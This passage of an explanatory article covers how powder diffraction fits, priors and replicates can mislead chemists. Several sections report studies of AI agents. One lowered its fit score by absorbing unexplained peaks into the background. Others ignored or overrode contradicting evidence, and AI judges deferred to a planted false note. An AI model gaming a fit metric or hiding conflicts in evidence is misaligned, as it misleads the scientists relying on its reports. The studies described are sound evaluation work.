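Leeman and colleagues fitted the tin sample's pattern well with the known pyrochlore and some tin dioxide, which is a sound reason not to claim a new material. However, the fit is not evidence that the tin and antimony are disordered. If the reports from the 1980s relied on X-rays alone, they could not have shown disorder in the tin or indium compounds either.

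The thermoelectric material AgSbTe₂ presents a similar difficulty because its silver and antimony ions have 46 and 48 electrons. *On the ambient conditions crystal structure of AgSbTe2* (2025) reports that neither X-ray nor neutron diffraction could determine the structure. Raman spectroscopy, which measures vibrations, and nuclear magnetic resonance both identified one ordered arrangement.

### Why a better fit can be a worse model

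Extra adjustable quantities can let a refinement fit noise or compensate for a mistake, and lowering the symmetry of a model adds many of them. In the predicted cubic structure of Mg₃NiO₄, symmetry fixes the positions of all eight atoms in the cell, so the cell edge is the only adjustable geometric quantity. Without symmetry, the program could adjust 27 geometric quantities: three cell edges, three cell angles, and three coordinates for each of seven atoms relative to the eighth.

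Schlesinger and colleagues found several structures that fit the powder pattern of difluoroquinacridone. They warned, in a passage quoted by Leeman and colleagues, that a plausible structure with a good fit "does not justify the attribute 'correct structure'".

The score can also change while the structure stays the same. Wang and colleagues refined one scan of silicon twice, once with the raw X-ray counts and once with the pattern rescaled to a standard height. Rwp fell from 37.8 to 15.4 per cent, although both refinements gave a cell edge of 5.43189 ångströms and the same symmetry. It fell because their software divides each squared error by the measured intensity, but never by less than one. After rescaling, 3,603 of the 3,801 points had intensities below one, so errors at those points counted for less. Wang and colleagues treat an Rwp above about 20 per cent as unreliable, so the same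 structure would have failed with the raw counts and passed after rescaling.

### Agents that work towards a better fit

An AI agent can try many more models than a person can, which gives it more chances to find the right structure, but also to find a wrong one that fits. *Verifiable pXRD* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that propose a structure, calculate its pattern, compare that pattern with the data and revise the structure.

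The main benchmark contains 200 simulated patterns, each from one phase. The agent received the chemical formula, the X-ray wavelength and the pattern, and had to return a complete structure. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the true structure within set tolerances. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 27 per cent of the problems without tools. It solved 52 per cent with a programming environment and a structure database, and 57 per cent when it also had crystallography software.

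The success rate reached 69 per cent when the agent also had a better interface to one program and 139 words of instructions, which another agent had written after studying 50 practice problems. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this gain to guidance about the task and how it was marked. The instructions tell the agent to write out each plausible ordering separately instead of combining them into sites that elements share at random. This suited the benchmark because all 100 structures in its more familiar half were ordered. In a laboratory, the same advice could lead an agent to report an ordering that the data do not show.

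Rwp was good at ranking these structures. The agent made eight independent attempts at each of 20 of the problems. At least one attempt found the correct structure for 18 of them, and in all 18 the candidate with the lowest Rwp was the correct one.

Rwp was less useful for deciding when to stop. Of the agent's 200 first attempts, 141 included the correct structure and 59 did not. Stopping whenever Rwp was at or below 6.66 per cent would have accepted 7 of the 59 failures and sent 44 successes back for more work. A limit of 5.924 per cent would have accepted only one failure but sent back 72 successes. Chen and colleagues chose both limits after seeing the results, so a laboratory setting a limit in advance would probably do worse.

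Refinement sometimes made a structure worse. PXRDGen, a model that generates structures from diffraction patterns, solved 47 of the 100 more familiar problems on its first try. Chen and colleagues then ran its accompanying refinement procedure. The median residual fell from 93.79 to 51.60 per cent among the 76 structures they could compare, but the number of correct answers fell to 32. They caution that the procedure's numerical behaviour contributed to this. Since 51.60 per cent is still a very poor fit, the result mostly shows that improving a bad fit can move the atoms away from their true positions.

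The second part of the study used 15 measured patterns from the Precursor Genome, a collection of reactions between pairs of powders. Every reaction combined tungsten oxide with a compound of another metal, at temperatures between 200 and 900 °C. The agent's input specified the starting powders, the temperature and the instrument, but not the number of phases in the product. Chen and colleagues compared its answers with the analyses deposited in the collection. They treat those analyses as a reference and not as the truth.

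To prepare for these patterns, a second agent practised on simulated mixtures whose phases it knew. Its practice score gave 60 points for the fit and 40 for the phases, structures and proportions, so a perfect fit with every phase wrong could still have earned 60. After one set of failures, the agent wrote a search tool that looks for chemically similar structures when the right one is missing from the library. The tool and 331 words of guidance formed the learned package. Some agents received the code for the simulator and the scoring program, either instead of this package or in addition to it.

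The strontium sample was a test of whether this helped. According to the deposited analysis, it was 24.8 per cent Sr₂WO₅, whose structure was missing from the agents' library. An agent with the search tool could find Ba₂ReO₅, replace the barium with strontium and the rhenium with tungsten, and test the result.

| Analysis | Mean Rwp over the 15 patterns | Attempts that found Sr₂WO₅ |
|---|---|---|
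| Deposited analysis | 12.59% | reference |
| Agent alone | 7.90% | 0 of 9 |
| Agent with the learned package | 6.71% | 3 of 9 |
| Agent with the simulator and scoring code | 5.98% | 0 of 9 |
| Agent with both | 6.49% | 5 of 9 |

The agents with the best average fit never found Sr₂WO₅. One of them reached an Rwp of 8.98 per cent on the strontium sample by using eight phases, while an agent that found Sr₂WO₅ could not get below 13.40 per cent because the rest of its model was poor. A third agent, Claude Opus 5, reached 9.74 per cent by treating 12 unexplained peaks as part of the background. Without those background peaks, its Rwp was about 15.8 per cent. A laboratory that ranked these three analyses by Rwp alone would have placed both of those that missed Sr₂WO₅ above the one that found it.

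Most of the successful analyses scored between 6 and 8 per cent, so a good fit and the right phases usually went together once an agent had thought of Sr₂WO₅. But the deposited analysis came from the same diffraction pattern, so the agents' agreement with it does not independently confirm that the phase was there.

Other samples show why the agents' results cannot be graded against the deposited analyses. For the copper sample, the deposited model had seven phases and an Rwp of 45.05 per cent. The agents used two phases and averaged 6.80 per cent, or 5.40 with the learned package. Their better fit did not come from adding phases, and their simpler answer may well be right. For the calcium sample, the agents reported about twice as much calcium carbonate as the deposited analysis. Chen and colleagues say that such disagreements need further experimental work.

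Chen and colleagues also acknowledge several limits. The 15 samples are chemically related, and people had seen the patterns while designing the system. The agents ran on different dates and used different amounts of computing. The researchers added six of the nine strontium attempts after seeing the first three, and all nine concern the same specimen.

### Simulated and measured patterns

Most programs that read diffraction patterns learn from simulated patterns, because researchers can make millions of them and know the correct answer for each. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues investigated why these programs do worse on measured patterns. They compared measured patterns with the calculated patterns of the best candidates in a database, using a correlation that equals 1 when two patterns have exactly the same shape.

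The main correctable problem was that the peaks were slightly out of place, largely because the calculated unit cells did not quite match the real ones. A program trained to remove noise worked well on simulated patterns, but on 25 measured patterns the median correlation went from 0.318 to 0.315. Sliding the same 25 patterns sideways by up to half a degree raised it to 0.504. In a larger test on 306 patterns, a slide of up to one degree raised the median from 0.146 to 0.385.

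A higher correlation does not show that a candidate is correct, though. The software keeps the best position it tries, so sliding can also raise the correlation of a wrong candidate. For example, a slide of one degree could align the main peaks of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide.

Even after sliding, the correlations were far below the roughly 0.9 typical of simulated patterns. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to altered peak heights, for example from preferred orientation, and to cells that differ from the calculated ones by different amounts in different directions. Their refinement software, which adjusts the cell but leaves the atoms where the database put them, finished on 127 of 146 measured patterns the team had set aside for testing, and only two of those had an Rwp of 20 or less.

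The gap also affected judgements of symmetry. A program that sorts patterns into the seven crystal systems, the broad classes of crystal symmetry, correctly classified 44.1 per cent of simulated patterns and 27.5 per cent of measured ones. After further training on measured patterns, it scored 49.4 per cent on measured patterns it had not seen. Woo, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *PXRD-Bench*, report that some structure-generating models gain nothing from measured patterns, and that unfamiliar structure types and two-phase mixtures remain difficult.

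### Questions for powder diffraction

The value of a pattern depends on the question as much as on the quality of the data.

| Question | What powder XRD can usually do |
|---|---|
| Does the sample contain crystals? | Settle it, unless they are very few or very small |
| Is a particular known phase a major part of the sample? | Settle it, if no other plausible phase has nearly the same pattern |
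| How large is the unit cell? | Settle it accurately, once the phase is known and the instrument is aligned |
| Are two metals ordered? | Settle it if they differ enough in electrons to produce a clear extra peak; otherwise leave it open |
| Is there a minor phase? | Detect it if its peaks are strong and separate enough |
| Where are the light atoms? | Give weak evidence, especially beside heavy atoms such as lead |
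| How much glass is there? | Not measure it without a standard or a similar calibration |
| Which elements are present, and in what proportions? | Give indirect evidence that needs a separate composition measurement |
| Is this the only structure that fits? | Not settle it by the quality of the fit |

Powder diffraction is often better at ruling out a structure than at establishing one. A single missing peak was strong evidence against ordered Mg₃NiO₄. The ordered tin pyrochlore has no comparable peak, so even a perfect match would leave the disordered form almost as likely as before the measurement.

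## When prior knowledge settles an ambiguous measurement

When two structures fit a diffraction pattern equally well, a chemist can often still choose between them from the starting materials and the furnace temperature. This is usually sensible, since a sample made from magnesium oxide and nickel oxide won't contain lead, however well a lead compound fits the pattern. In *Knowledge-Driven XRD Phase Identification via Multi-View Retrieval and Explanation*, Mohamed and Stricker (2026) accept that diffraction alone can't always identify a phase, and they use chemical composition to narrow the choice. Known chemistry can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Szymanski and colleagues report that the A-Lab had 72 combinations of powders and temperatures to consider for one target, CaTiNiP₂O₉. The software dropped 24 of them because earlier runs had shown that calcium hydroxide turns into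 calcium oxide below 700 °C, so recipes with the hydroxide would only repeat others.

Prior knowledge can also correct a bad reading. In *Automated Labs*, Dartsi (2025) describes heating calcium carbonate and vanadium oxide together at 600 °C in argon. The phase-search software fitted the pattern as 83 per cent calcium vanadium oxide and 17 per cent calcium carbide. But nothing in the recipe could have removed the oxygen to form a carbide, and the fit was mediocre. When Dartsi's group asked the language model GPT-4o what the recipe would produce, it gave probabilities of about 0.1 for the carbide, 0.6 for the oxide and 0.3 for a mixture of the two.

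Reasonable assumptions sometimes fail, though, including the assumption that the elements in the crucible at the start are still there at the end. When Szymanski and colleagues measured the composition of a failed attempt at CaCr₂P₂O₉, they found 0.37 phosphorus atoms for every metal atom instead of the expected 0.66, because much of the phosphate had evaporated. A program that assumed no phosphorus was lost would have favoured phases containing too much of it.

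### Counting the same belief twice

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to give the posterior odds, which shows how much of a conclusion comes from the measurement. Suppose a laboratory is 90 per cent sure of its target before the experiment, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the target and its main rival fit the data equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds are still 9 to 1. The laboratory might announce that it has confirmed the target with 90 per cent confidence, but all of that confidence came from prior knowledge.

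The problem gets worse if the software that reads the pattern has the same prior belief built in. It reports 90 per cent, and a scientist or a planning program treats this as the strength of the measurement alone. Combining it with the original 90 per cent gives odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8 per cent. The multiplication would be correct if the second 9 came from independent evidence, but here both come from the same belief, so confidence has risen without new evidence.

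Now suppose that only 20 per cent of such targets are correct. Over 100 targets with equally ambiguous patterns, the laboratory would expect about one mistake but make 80. Most of this gap comes from the original overconfidence, since 90 per cent confidence already implies only ten mistakes. Good data could correct an overconfident prior, but counting the prior twice makes that harder. The table shows what happens when the data favour the rival by ten to one.

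| Starting point | Odds for the target before the data | Probability of the target after the data |
|---|---|---|
| The true success rate, 20% | 0.25 | 2.4% |
| The 90% prior, counted once | 9 | 47% |
| The 90% prior, counted twice | 81 | 89% |

Double-counting a prior also penalises surprising discoveries. Suppose a structure has a prior probability of 1 per cent, and the data are a hundred times more likely if the structure is correct than if it is not. The posterior probability is about 50 per cent, which justifies another measurement. If the software has already applied the low prior and someone applies it again, the probability falls to about 1 per cent, and the laboratory will probably ignore the result. A low prior is often right, because most surprising readings are mistakes. But double-counting it does the most damage to the least expected results, which are the ones that would teach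 chemists the most.

### How a prediction influences the reading

A prediction can affect how a measurement is interpreted through the choice of candidate structures for the software. The candidate list for the A-Lab's classifier always included the target, but it included a disordered alternative only if the catalogue contained one. Leaving a structure off the list amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero, which no measurement can raise.

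Software may also favour phases that calculations predict to be stable. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (November 2026) weighted candidate phases by thermodynamic likelihood before fitting them, and a diffraction specialist then compared the results with alternative fits. The weighting helps remove absurd candidates. But if a laboratory chose its target because the same calculations predicted it to be stable, the weighting favours the target a second time. With the A-Lab's failed target La₅Mn₅O₁₆, for example, the probable error in the computed energy of LaMnO₃ would also have made weighted software less likely to identify the LaMnO₃ that formed.

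A language model can supply prior knowledge from the scientific literature. Dartsi's group has turned its test with GPT-4o into a program that ranks interpretations from Dara, the phase-search program. According to hackingmaterials' *Automated Interpretation Framework (AIF)*, the project's code page, GPT-4o rates each phase's plausibility given the starting powders, temperature, atmosphere and heating time. A second score compares the combined composition of the proposed phases with that of the target. The program uses these two scores to form a prior, then updates it with the quality of the fit to get a posterior.

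The code page gives a sample output for a mixture of zirconium titanate and zirconium oxide, with a prior of 88.5 per cent and a posterior of 92.3 per cent. If these are ordinary probabilities, the odds rose from 7.7 to 12.0, so the diffraction pattern multiplied them by only about 1.6. The program usefully prints both numbers, since the posterior alone would not show that most of the confidence was there before the fit. Mohamed and Stricker's system, by contrast, combines its classifier, pattern search and composition search into a single confidence score.

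The composition score cannot show whether the ingredients reacted. If nothing evaporates, the products must contain the same elements in the same proportions as the ingredients, so it is reasonable to check that they match. But unreacted powders match just as well as a finished product.

The A-Lab's search for CaFe₂P₂O₉ shows why software should be able to leave a pattern unidentified. At 800 °C, the set of powders that later produced the target gave peaks that matched no phase in either of the laboratory's databases. When two sets of powders formed the same intermediate phases, the planning program normally tested only one of them at higher temperatures. Because of the unexplained peaks, it treated this set as a separate case and heated it further. If the software had matched those peaks to the most plausible known phase, the program might never have tested this set at higher temperatures.

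### Agents that keep the expected answer

The study of more than 25,000 agent runs that Bisht and colleagues cited is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). It used a testing framework called Corral to set tasks for three language models. In one task, an agent had to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and precipitates.

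The rates at which agents neglected evidence come from 626 of these runs. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the record of each run into a diagram of every hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement and commitment, with a link wherever one affected another. The researchers then searched the diagrams for particular patterns.

| Pattern | Definition | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence non-uptake | The agent collects evidence and never uses it | 68% |
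| Untested claim | No test is linked to a hypothesis | 53% |
| Fixed belief | The agent never revises a hypothesis | 71% |
| Revision after refutation | Evidence leads the agent to a new hypothesis | 26% |
| Convergent evidence | Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

These figures are not as bad as they look. A run counts towards the 68 per cent if it contains even one unused result, so agents that collect more evidence have more chances to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its hypotheses after a refutation in 41 per cent of its runs, more often than the other two models, but it also had the highest rate of unused evidence, at 81 per cent. The rate was higher in routine procedures (82 per cent) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60 per cent), perhaps because routine tools produce a lot of output that doesn't matter. An agent also has no reason to revise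 its first hypothesis if that hypothesis is correct.

The labelling method may also have inflated the rate. Claude was instructed to omit any link it was uncertain about, and a missing link can make evidence look unused. Experts agreed with 95.7 per cent of the labels in a sample of 25 runs, but they seem to have checked only the labels Claude produced, which would not reveal the links it missed.

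More worryingly, the agents sometimes neither revised a hypothesis nor suggested an alternative when evidence contradicted it. This happened in 23 per cent of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 per cent with GPT-4o and 8 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B. All three models are well behind the best available in late 2026, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

Changing the data tests more directly whether an agent uses them. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with newer models and 18 questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. They made versions of each dataset in which the evidence for the correct answer was intact, missing or reversed. They might reverse it by moving a gene's activity from one type of cell to another. They checked every edit with a statistic chosen in advance.

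The three Claude models that Zhang and Li tested averaged 95 per cent on the original data and 83 per cent with no data at all. When the evidence pointed to a different answer, the agents followed it in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent. Zhang and Li credited an agent with "evidence-grounded" accuracy only if it answered correctly at first, reacted when the evidence disappeared and followed the evidence when it reversed. By that measure, the average fell to 41 per cent. In one run, an agent had to choose the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels, but the researchers had deleted the right gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

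A biologist who knows that PECAM1 marks these cells might reasonably suspect a corrupted file and keep the original answer, but a careful one would report the conflict. Most of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal didn't mention a conflict. Even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, agents followed it in only 67 per cent of runs. Some of the failures with missing evidence occurred because the test required agents to pick an option. When Zhang and Li let them answer that the data were insufficient, the credit agents received for unsupported answers fell by more than half.

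The best evidence that prior knowledge was interfering comes from ten questions in which Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, while accuracy with data barely changed. When the evidence was reversed, the agents followed it in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58 per cent, so they had been able to analyse the data all along. Zhang and Li caution that the codes remove other clues besides the gene's identity, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation. They also mention that another benchmark, scBench-Long, swaps labels in one of its tests. A diffraction laboratory could run a similar experiment by giving its agent a scan of one sample with another sample's target attached.

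Even a short note can distort an interpretation. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that use tools to check another agent's work. They added a false note, attributed to an authority, about what an earlier screening had found. The judges then got wrong up to 40 per cent of the verdicts they would otherwise have got right, even though they had collected decisive evidence. Some reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note, some invented support for it, and some stopped looking once they found anything that agreed with it. A laboratory file that names the expected product could have a similar effect, although Brown and colleagues did not test diffraction.

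An agent may even raise the right objection and then dismiss it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that reported a hypothesis as refuted because no model exceeded 85 per cent accuracy on data the agent had simulated. The agent acknowledged that its simulated data might be harder than real data, but rejected this explanation with three irrelevant arguments, even though an earlier version of its simulation, with a stronger signal, had produced 100 per cent accuracy.

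Expectations can also influence which data an agent collects. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies this in language models and traces the research to a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants learn that 2, 4, 6 obeys a rule and try to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. Someone who suspects "each number is two more than the last" may test only sets such as 8, 10, 12, which also obey the real rule, "any increasing numbers". Testing 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake. Similarly, a diffraction scan that covers only the peaks shared by the target and its rival cannot distinguish between them.

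### Lessons from structural biology

Structural biologists have long known that a template can create the evidence that seems to support it. In electron cryomicroscopy, they take extremely noisy images of many frozen copies of a molecule and combine them. Software often does this by aligning each image with a template of what the molecule should look like.

In a well-known demonstration called "Einstein from noise", the template is a photograph of Albert Einstein and the images contain only random noise. *Einstein from Noise* (2024) describes how software shifts each image to the position where it best matches the photograph, then averages the shifted images. Einstein's face appears in the average. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the structural biologist Helen Saibil, reproduces this result for 1,000 images.

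A simpler case shows why. Each row of data is 100 random numbers with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the template is blank except for a bright point at position 50. Sliding a row to best match the template puts its largest number, typically about 2.5, at position 50. The average of thousands of these aligned rows therefore has a spike of about 2.5 at position 50 and is close to zero everywhere else, and adding more rows makes the spike clearer. Without the sliding, the average would be flat.

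With a real picture, the software matches many features at once. An image is a sum of waves, each with a height and a timing, and the timings largely determine where edges and shapes appear. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) cites a proof that, for a common kind of random noise, the timings in the average converge on those of the template. The average can therefore look like the template picture of Einstein even if its waves have different heights.

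Selecting images can have the same effect as sliding them. *Structure from Noise* (2025) reports that if software keeps only the pieces of pure noise that most resemble a set of templates, their averages resemble the templates. A laboratory that scanned many poor samples and averaged the ones most like its target could likewise get a resemblance that came from the selection. Refinement software can also make a pattern look more like the candidate, though it does this by shifting peaks and stretching unit cells, not by averaging noise.

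Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, developed a test for this problem. They replaced the finest detail in the images with noise and repeated the whole analysis. Any agreement that remained between two halves of the data at that level of detail had to come from the processing. If F is the agreement with the real images and N is the agreement after the substitution, the corrected value is

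(F − N) / (1 − N)

If F is 0.6 and N is 0.2, for example, the genuine agreement is 0.5.

Protein crystallographers have a different safeguard. The traditional measure of how well their model fits is the R factor:

R = Σ |F(observed) − F(calculated)| / Σ F(observed)

Here F is the height of the wave from each set of planes in the crystal. Like Rwp, the R factor can fall even if the model is wrong. In *Free R value* (1992), Axel Brünger proposed setting aside some of the reflections, typically 5 to 10 per cent, before refinement begins, so that the software never uses them to adjust the model. The free R factor is the same formula applied only to those reflections, so a model that has merely adapted to the other data should score badly.

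In *Where freedom is given, liberties are taken* (1995), Gerard Kleywegt and Alwyn Jones deliberately built a protein model with its chain running backwards, then refined it. The ordinary R factor was about 21 per cent, which would be respectable for a correct structure, but the free R factor was about 62 per cent, roughly what randomly placed atoms would give.

In powder diffraction, setting aside scattered points would prove little, because neighbouring points on the same peak contain nearly the same information. A laboratory could instead set aside a whole range of angles. For Mg₃NiO₄, it could fit the ordered structure to the data above 30 degrees and then test the prediction of a peak at 21.1 degrees, which would fail. Held-out data can reveal overfitting, but they cannot distinguish between two models that make the same predictions, so no range of angles would help with the tin pyrochlores,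 whose ordered and disordered structures have almost identical patterns.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, provides strong priors for most proteins. Crystallographers often use its predictions to supply the wave timings that their detectors can't record. This is efficient, but a map calculated from measured wave heights and predicted timings tends to resemble the prediction. A fair comparison between a model and a map therefore requires a map made without that model.

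In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 experimental maps. They calculated the maps without using the published models of the same proteins, so those models had no advantage. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the map, the published models averaged 0.86 and the predictions 0.56. Many predictions matched their maps very closely, but some parts that AlphaFold rated highly reliable were clearly wrong for the crystal being studied.

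The typical distance between matching atoms in AlphaFold's prediction and the published model was about 1.0 ångström. Not all of this difference is AlphaFold's error, because a protein can change shape with its surroundings. Two experimental structures of the same protein in different kinds of crystal typically differed by about 0.6 ångströms. So the predictions were excellent starting points, but they were far enough off that a biologist who needed the exact shape of a binding site would still have to measure it.

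### Checks for a laboratory

The simplest safeguard is to report the likelihood ratio separately from the prior. For one of the tin pyrochlores, a laboratory could write that the pattern fits the ordered and disordered forms about equally well, and that stability calculations favour the ordered form by, say, nine to one. A reader who trusts the calculations will conclude that order is 90 per cent likely, while one who thinks such predictions are right only 20 per cent of the time will put it at 20 per cent. Both can see that the diffraction pattern didn't settle the question. Chang and colleagues' program CrystalShift already calculates the evidence for different combinations of phases, and dividing one of these values by another gives a likelihood ratio. A difference in Rwp cannot simply replace this ratio.

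A prior can also help choose which candidates to check without affecting whether they are accepted. In *Gan Jiang*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use agreement between different search methods to decide which structures their diffraction agent should inspect first, but that agreement cannot override a failed check against the measured peaks.

Hiding the target from the interpreter prevents a more direct influence. This is harder in diffraction than with gene names, because the elements in a sample affect how it scatters X-rays and the interpreter eventually needs to know them. Even if the target's name is hidden, a recipe of three parts magnesium oxide to one part nickel oxide strongly hints at it. One solution is to reveal the information in stages. The interpreter would first describe the peaks and possible unit cells, then receive the list of elements and propose phases. After recording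 those answers, it would see the recipe and the target. If the verdict changed only when the target's name appeared, the name would have caused the change. Telling an agent to ignore the target probably won't be enough, since Brown and colleagues found that simple countermeasures reduced the bias but didn't remove it. A human specialist who checks the fit should work from the same staged file.

Decoy targets can measure how much bias remains. The laboratory gives the software scans of known samples, some labelled with the correct target and others with a plausible target that is not there. Researchers who identify proteins by mass spectrometry already do something similar when they add made-up protein sequences to the database they search. The results give the likelihood ratio of a "confirmed" verdict:

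likelihood ratio = share of real targets confirmed / share of decoys confirmed

Suppose the software confirms 90 per cent of real targets and 30 per cent of decoys. A positive verdict is then three times as likely for a real target as for a decoy, which raises a 20 per cent prior to only 43 per cent. If the software confirms just 2 per cent of decoys, a positive verdict is 45 times as likely for a real target, and the same prior rises to 92 per cent. These numbers mean little if the decoys are easy to reject, as an unrelated compound would be. For Mg₃NiO₄, a good decoy would be a sample of the known disordered oxide labelled as the ordered crystal.

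Finally, the laboratory can rerun its analysis with a flat prior, which gives every candidate the same starting probability. If a target with only one rival falls from 98.8 per cent to 50 per cent, the original confidence came entirely from the prior. But a flat prior can still favour one kind of structure if the list contains more versions of it. If a database contains ten ordered versions of a crystal and one disordered version, and all eleven fit equally well, the ordered versions together receive 91 per cent. Giving half the starting probability to the ordered group and half to the disordered structure would remove that advantage.

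## What replicates can and cannot show

Even when a measurement is interpreted without bias, a laboratory has to repeat the experiment to find out whether it would come out the same way again. But "three replicates" could mean three scans of one powder or the same recipe followed in three countries. A repetition can expose an error only if the cause of the error can vary between repeats.

| What the laboratory repeats | Errors this can expose | Errors that can remain hidden |
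|---|---|---|
| The reading: same sample, same instrument | Noise and momentary faults | Anything wrong with the sample |
| The sample preparation: a fresh portion of the same batch | Uneven mixing, a badly filled holder | A mistake in the synthesis |
| The synthesis batch: the whole recipe again | Weighing errors, contamination, swapped samples | A furnace that always runs hot, an impure stock of powder |
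| The instrument: same sample, different machine | Misalignment, faulty calibration | Anything wrong with the sample |
| The laboratory: other people, equipment and supplies | Dependence on local conditions and unwritten habits | A false assumption that everyone shares |

ScatterLab, a small robotic laboratory that makes gold nanoparticles, provides examples of several of these levels. In *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design*, Anker, Jensen and colleagues (2025) describe taking it to a synchrotron, a source of very bright X-rays. They gave the software the simulated scattering pattern of a decahedral gold particle about 5 nanometres across, but no recipe for making one. The software controlled 11 settings, including the volumes of six liquids and the brightness of three lamps. After 24 random experiments it began to learn from the results, and in experiment 41 it came close to the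 target pattern.

Anker and colleagues then repeated experiment 41 once on the same robot and got a similar pattern. This batch-level replicate makes a one-off accident less likely. They scanned the new batch for 15 minutes instead of one, which would cut the counting noise by a factor of nearly four but could not show how much a third batch would differ. They acknowledge that a single repetition does not fully confirm that the synthesis is reproducible.

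A chemist also tried the recipes from experiments 41 and 56 by hand, and the gold particles clumped together. Experiment 56 was the robot's last attempt at a second, larger target. Anker and colleagues suggest that the chemist added the gold solution less steadily than the robot, mixed it differently and used a different arrangement of lamps. They also can't rule out small differences in the chemicals. The failure shows that the written recipes left out something important, but too many conditions changed at once to identify what. The failure also doesn't show that the robot's particles had the wrong structure.

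### Why many readings are not many experiments

Suppose the amount of target in a product varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and each reading adds a random error of 2. If a laboratory makes m batches and takes k readings of each, the uncertainty in the average is

√[ 6²/m + 2²/(m × k) ]

Sixteen readings of one batch give an uncertainty of 6.0 points. One reading from each of four batches gives 3.2, and one from each of 16 batches gives 1.6. Extra readings of the same batch reduce only measurement error, so with one batch the uncertainty can't fall below the 6 points that come from variation between batches.

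The 16 readings will agree closely, so a scientist could mistake them for 16 experiments. That scientist would calculate an uncertainty of 2/√16, or 0.5 points, which is a twelfth of the true uncertainty.

For a fixed budget, the best number of readings per batch is roughly

k = √[ (cost of a batch / cost of a reading) × (2²/6²) ]

ScatterLab needed about 11 minutes to make a batch and wash the equipment, and about 2 minutes to collect the data. If its results varied as in this example, k would be 0.8, so the robot should take only one reading per batch. Repeated readings are more worthwhile when batches take longer to make or the instrument is noisier.

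If a robot fills ten wells from one flask of yeast, a mutation or contaminant in the flask can affect all ten. Ten cultures grown from separate colonies would be better evidence, and repeating the experiment on another day could also reveal a bad batch of nutrients.

In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that an updated version of the robot scientist Eve had made new discoveries about yeast. The system combines large language models with automated reasoning and laboratory robots to propose questions, recommend experiments and evaluate the results (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). The announcement does not give the number of replicates or specify whether they were wells, cultures or separate runs. Press releases often omit such details, but readers need them to judge how well the discoveries were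 validated.

### One recipe in ten laboratories

In *How Reproducible is the Synthesis of Zr–Porphyrin Metal–Organic Frameworks?*, Boström, Emmerling and colleagues (2024) tested how well two recipes worked in different laboratories. Metal–organic frameworks are porous crystals in which organic molecules, called linkers, join clusters of metal atoms. The recipes were for PCN-222 and PCN-224, which both contain zirconium clusters and the same linker, built around a ring-shaped molecule called porphyrin. The lead laboratory first checked that the scaled-up recipes could produce pure samples. Ten groups then followed the recipes, and the lead laboratory measured all their products by powder diffraction.

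| Product, before treatment with acid | PCN-222 recipe | PCN-224 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| The target alone | 1 | 0 |
| Disordered PCN-224 alone | 1 | 3 |
| A mixture of known frameworks | 4 | 3 |
| Intermediate, unidentified or poorly crystalline material | 4 | 4 |

The linkers form a regular checkerboard pattern in PCN-224 but not in the disordered version. As in the A-Lab dispute, the success rate depends on whether the disordered version counts. The recipe for PCN-224 worked in three of ten laboratories if it does, and in none if it doesn't. Even ten failures don't prove that the recipe never produces the ordered form. If it had a 26 per cent chance of doing so in each laboratory, all ten would still fail about 5 per cent of the time.

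The only pure sample of PCN-222 was a little uncertain, because the lead laboratory saw the material's characteristic low-angle peak but the group that made the sample had not. Boström and colleagues suggest that the grains may have been oriented differently in the two measurements, though the sample could also have recrystallised. Treatment with dilute acid later left one of the four mixtures as pure PCN-222.

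The instructions specified the solvent, temperature, time and concentrations, but the groups dissolved the ingredients in different ways and used vials of different sizes, from 20 to 50 millilitres, which affects the pressure during heating. Water probably also mattered, because zirconium chloride absorbs it from the air. Koschnick (2023), in *Influence of Water Content on Speciation and Phase Formation in Zr–Porphyrin-Based MOFs*, investigates water's role in forming disordered PCN-224 and argues that chemists often neglect it. One of the ten groups used water-free zirconium chloride and made no known framework with either recipe. This is consistent with water having mattered, but it is only one group.

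The study can't show how much of the variation came from differences between laboratories. It compared one sample of each material from each group, so ordinary variation between batches could have caused some of the failures. Boström and colleagues note that these syntheses can also be irreproducible within a single laboratory. Two batches from each group would have helped separate the causes. If a group's batches matched each other but not other groups' batches, local conditions would be the likely cause.

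Boström and colleagues suggest that chemists who report a new framework could include at least two independent syntheses by two or more researchers. They also point out that a new structure can be real even if only one researcher can make it. One well-identified sample is enough to show that a material exists. Showing that a recipe makes it reliably requires repeated batches, and showing that the recipe works elsewhere requires other laboratories to try it.

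Robots should improve reliability, because they can follow the same steps each time and record them. But they also keep constant many conditions that nobody thought to record, such as the shape of a vial. A robot could therefore make the same product fifty times from a recipe that fails in another laboratory.

### Random error and shared bias

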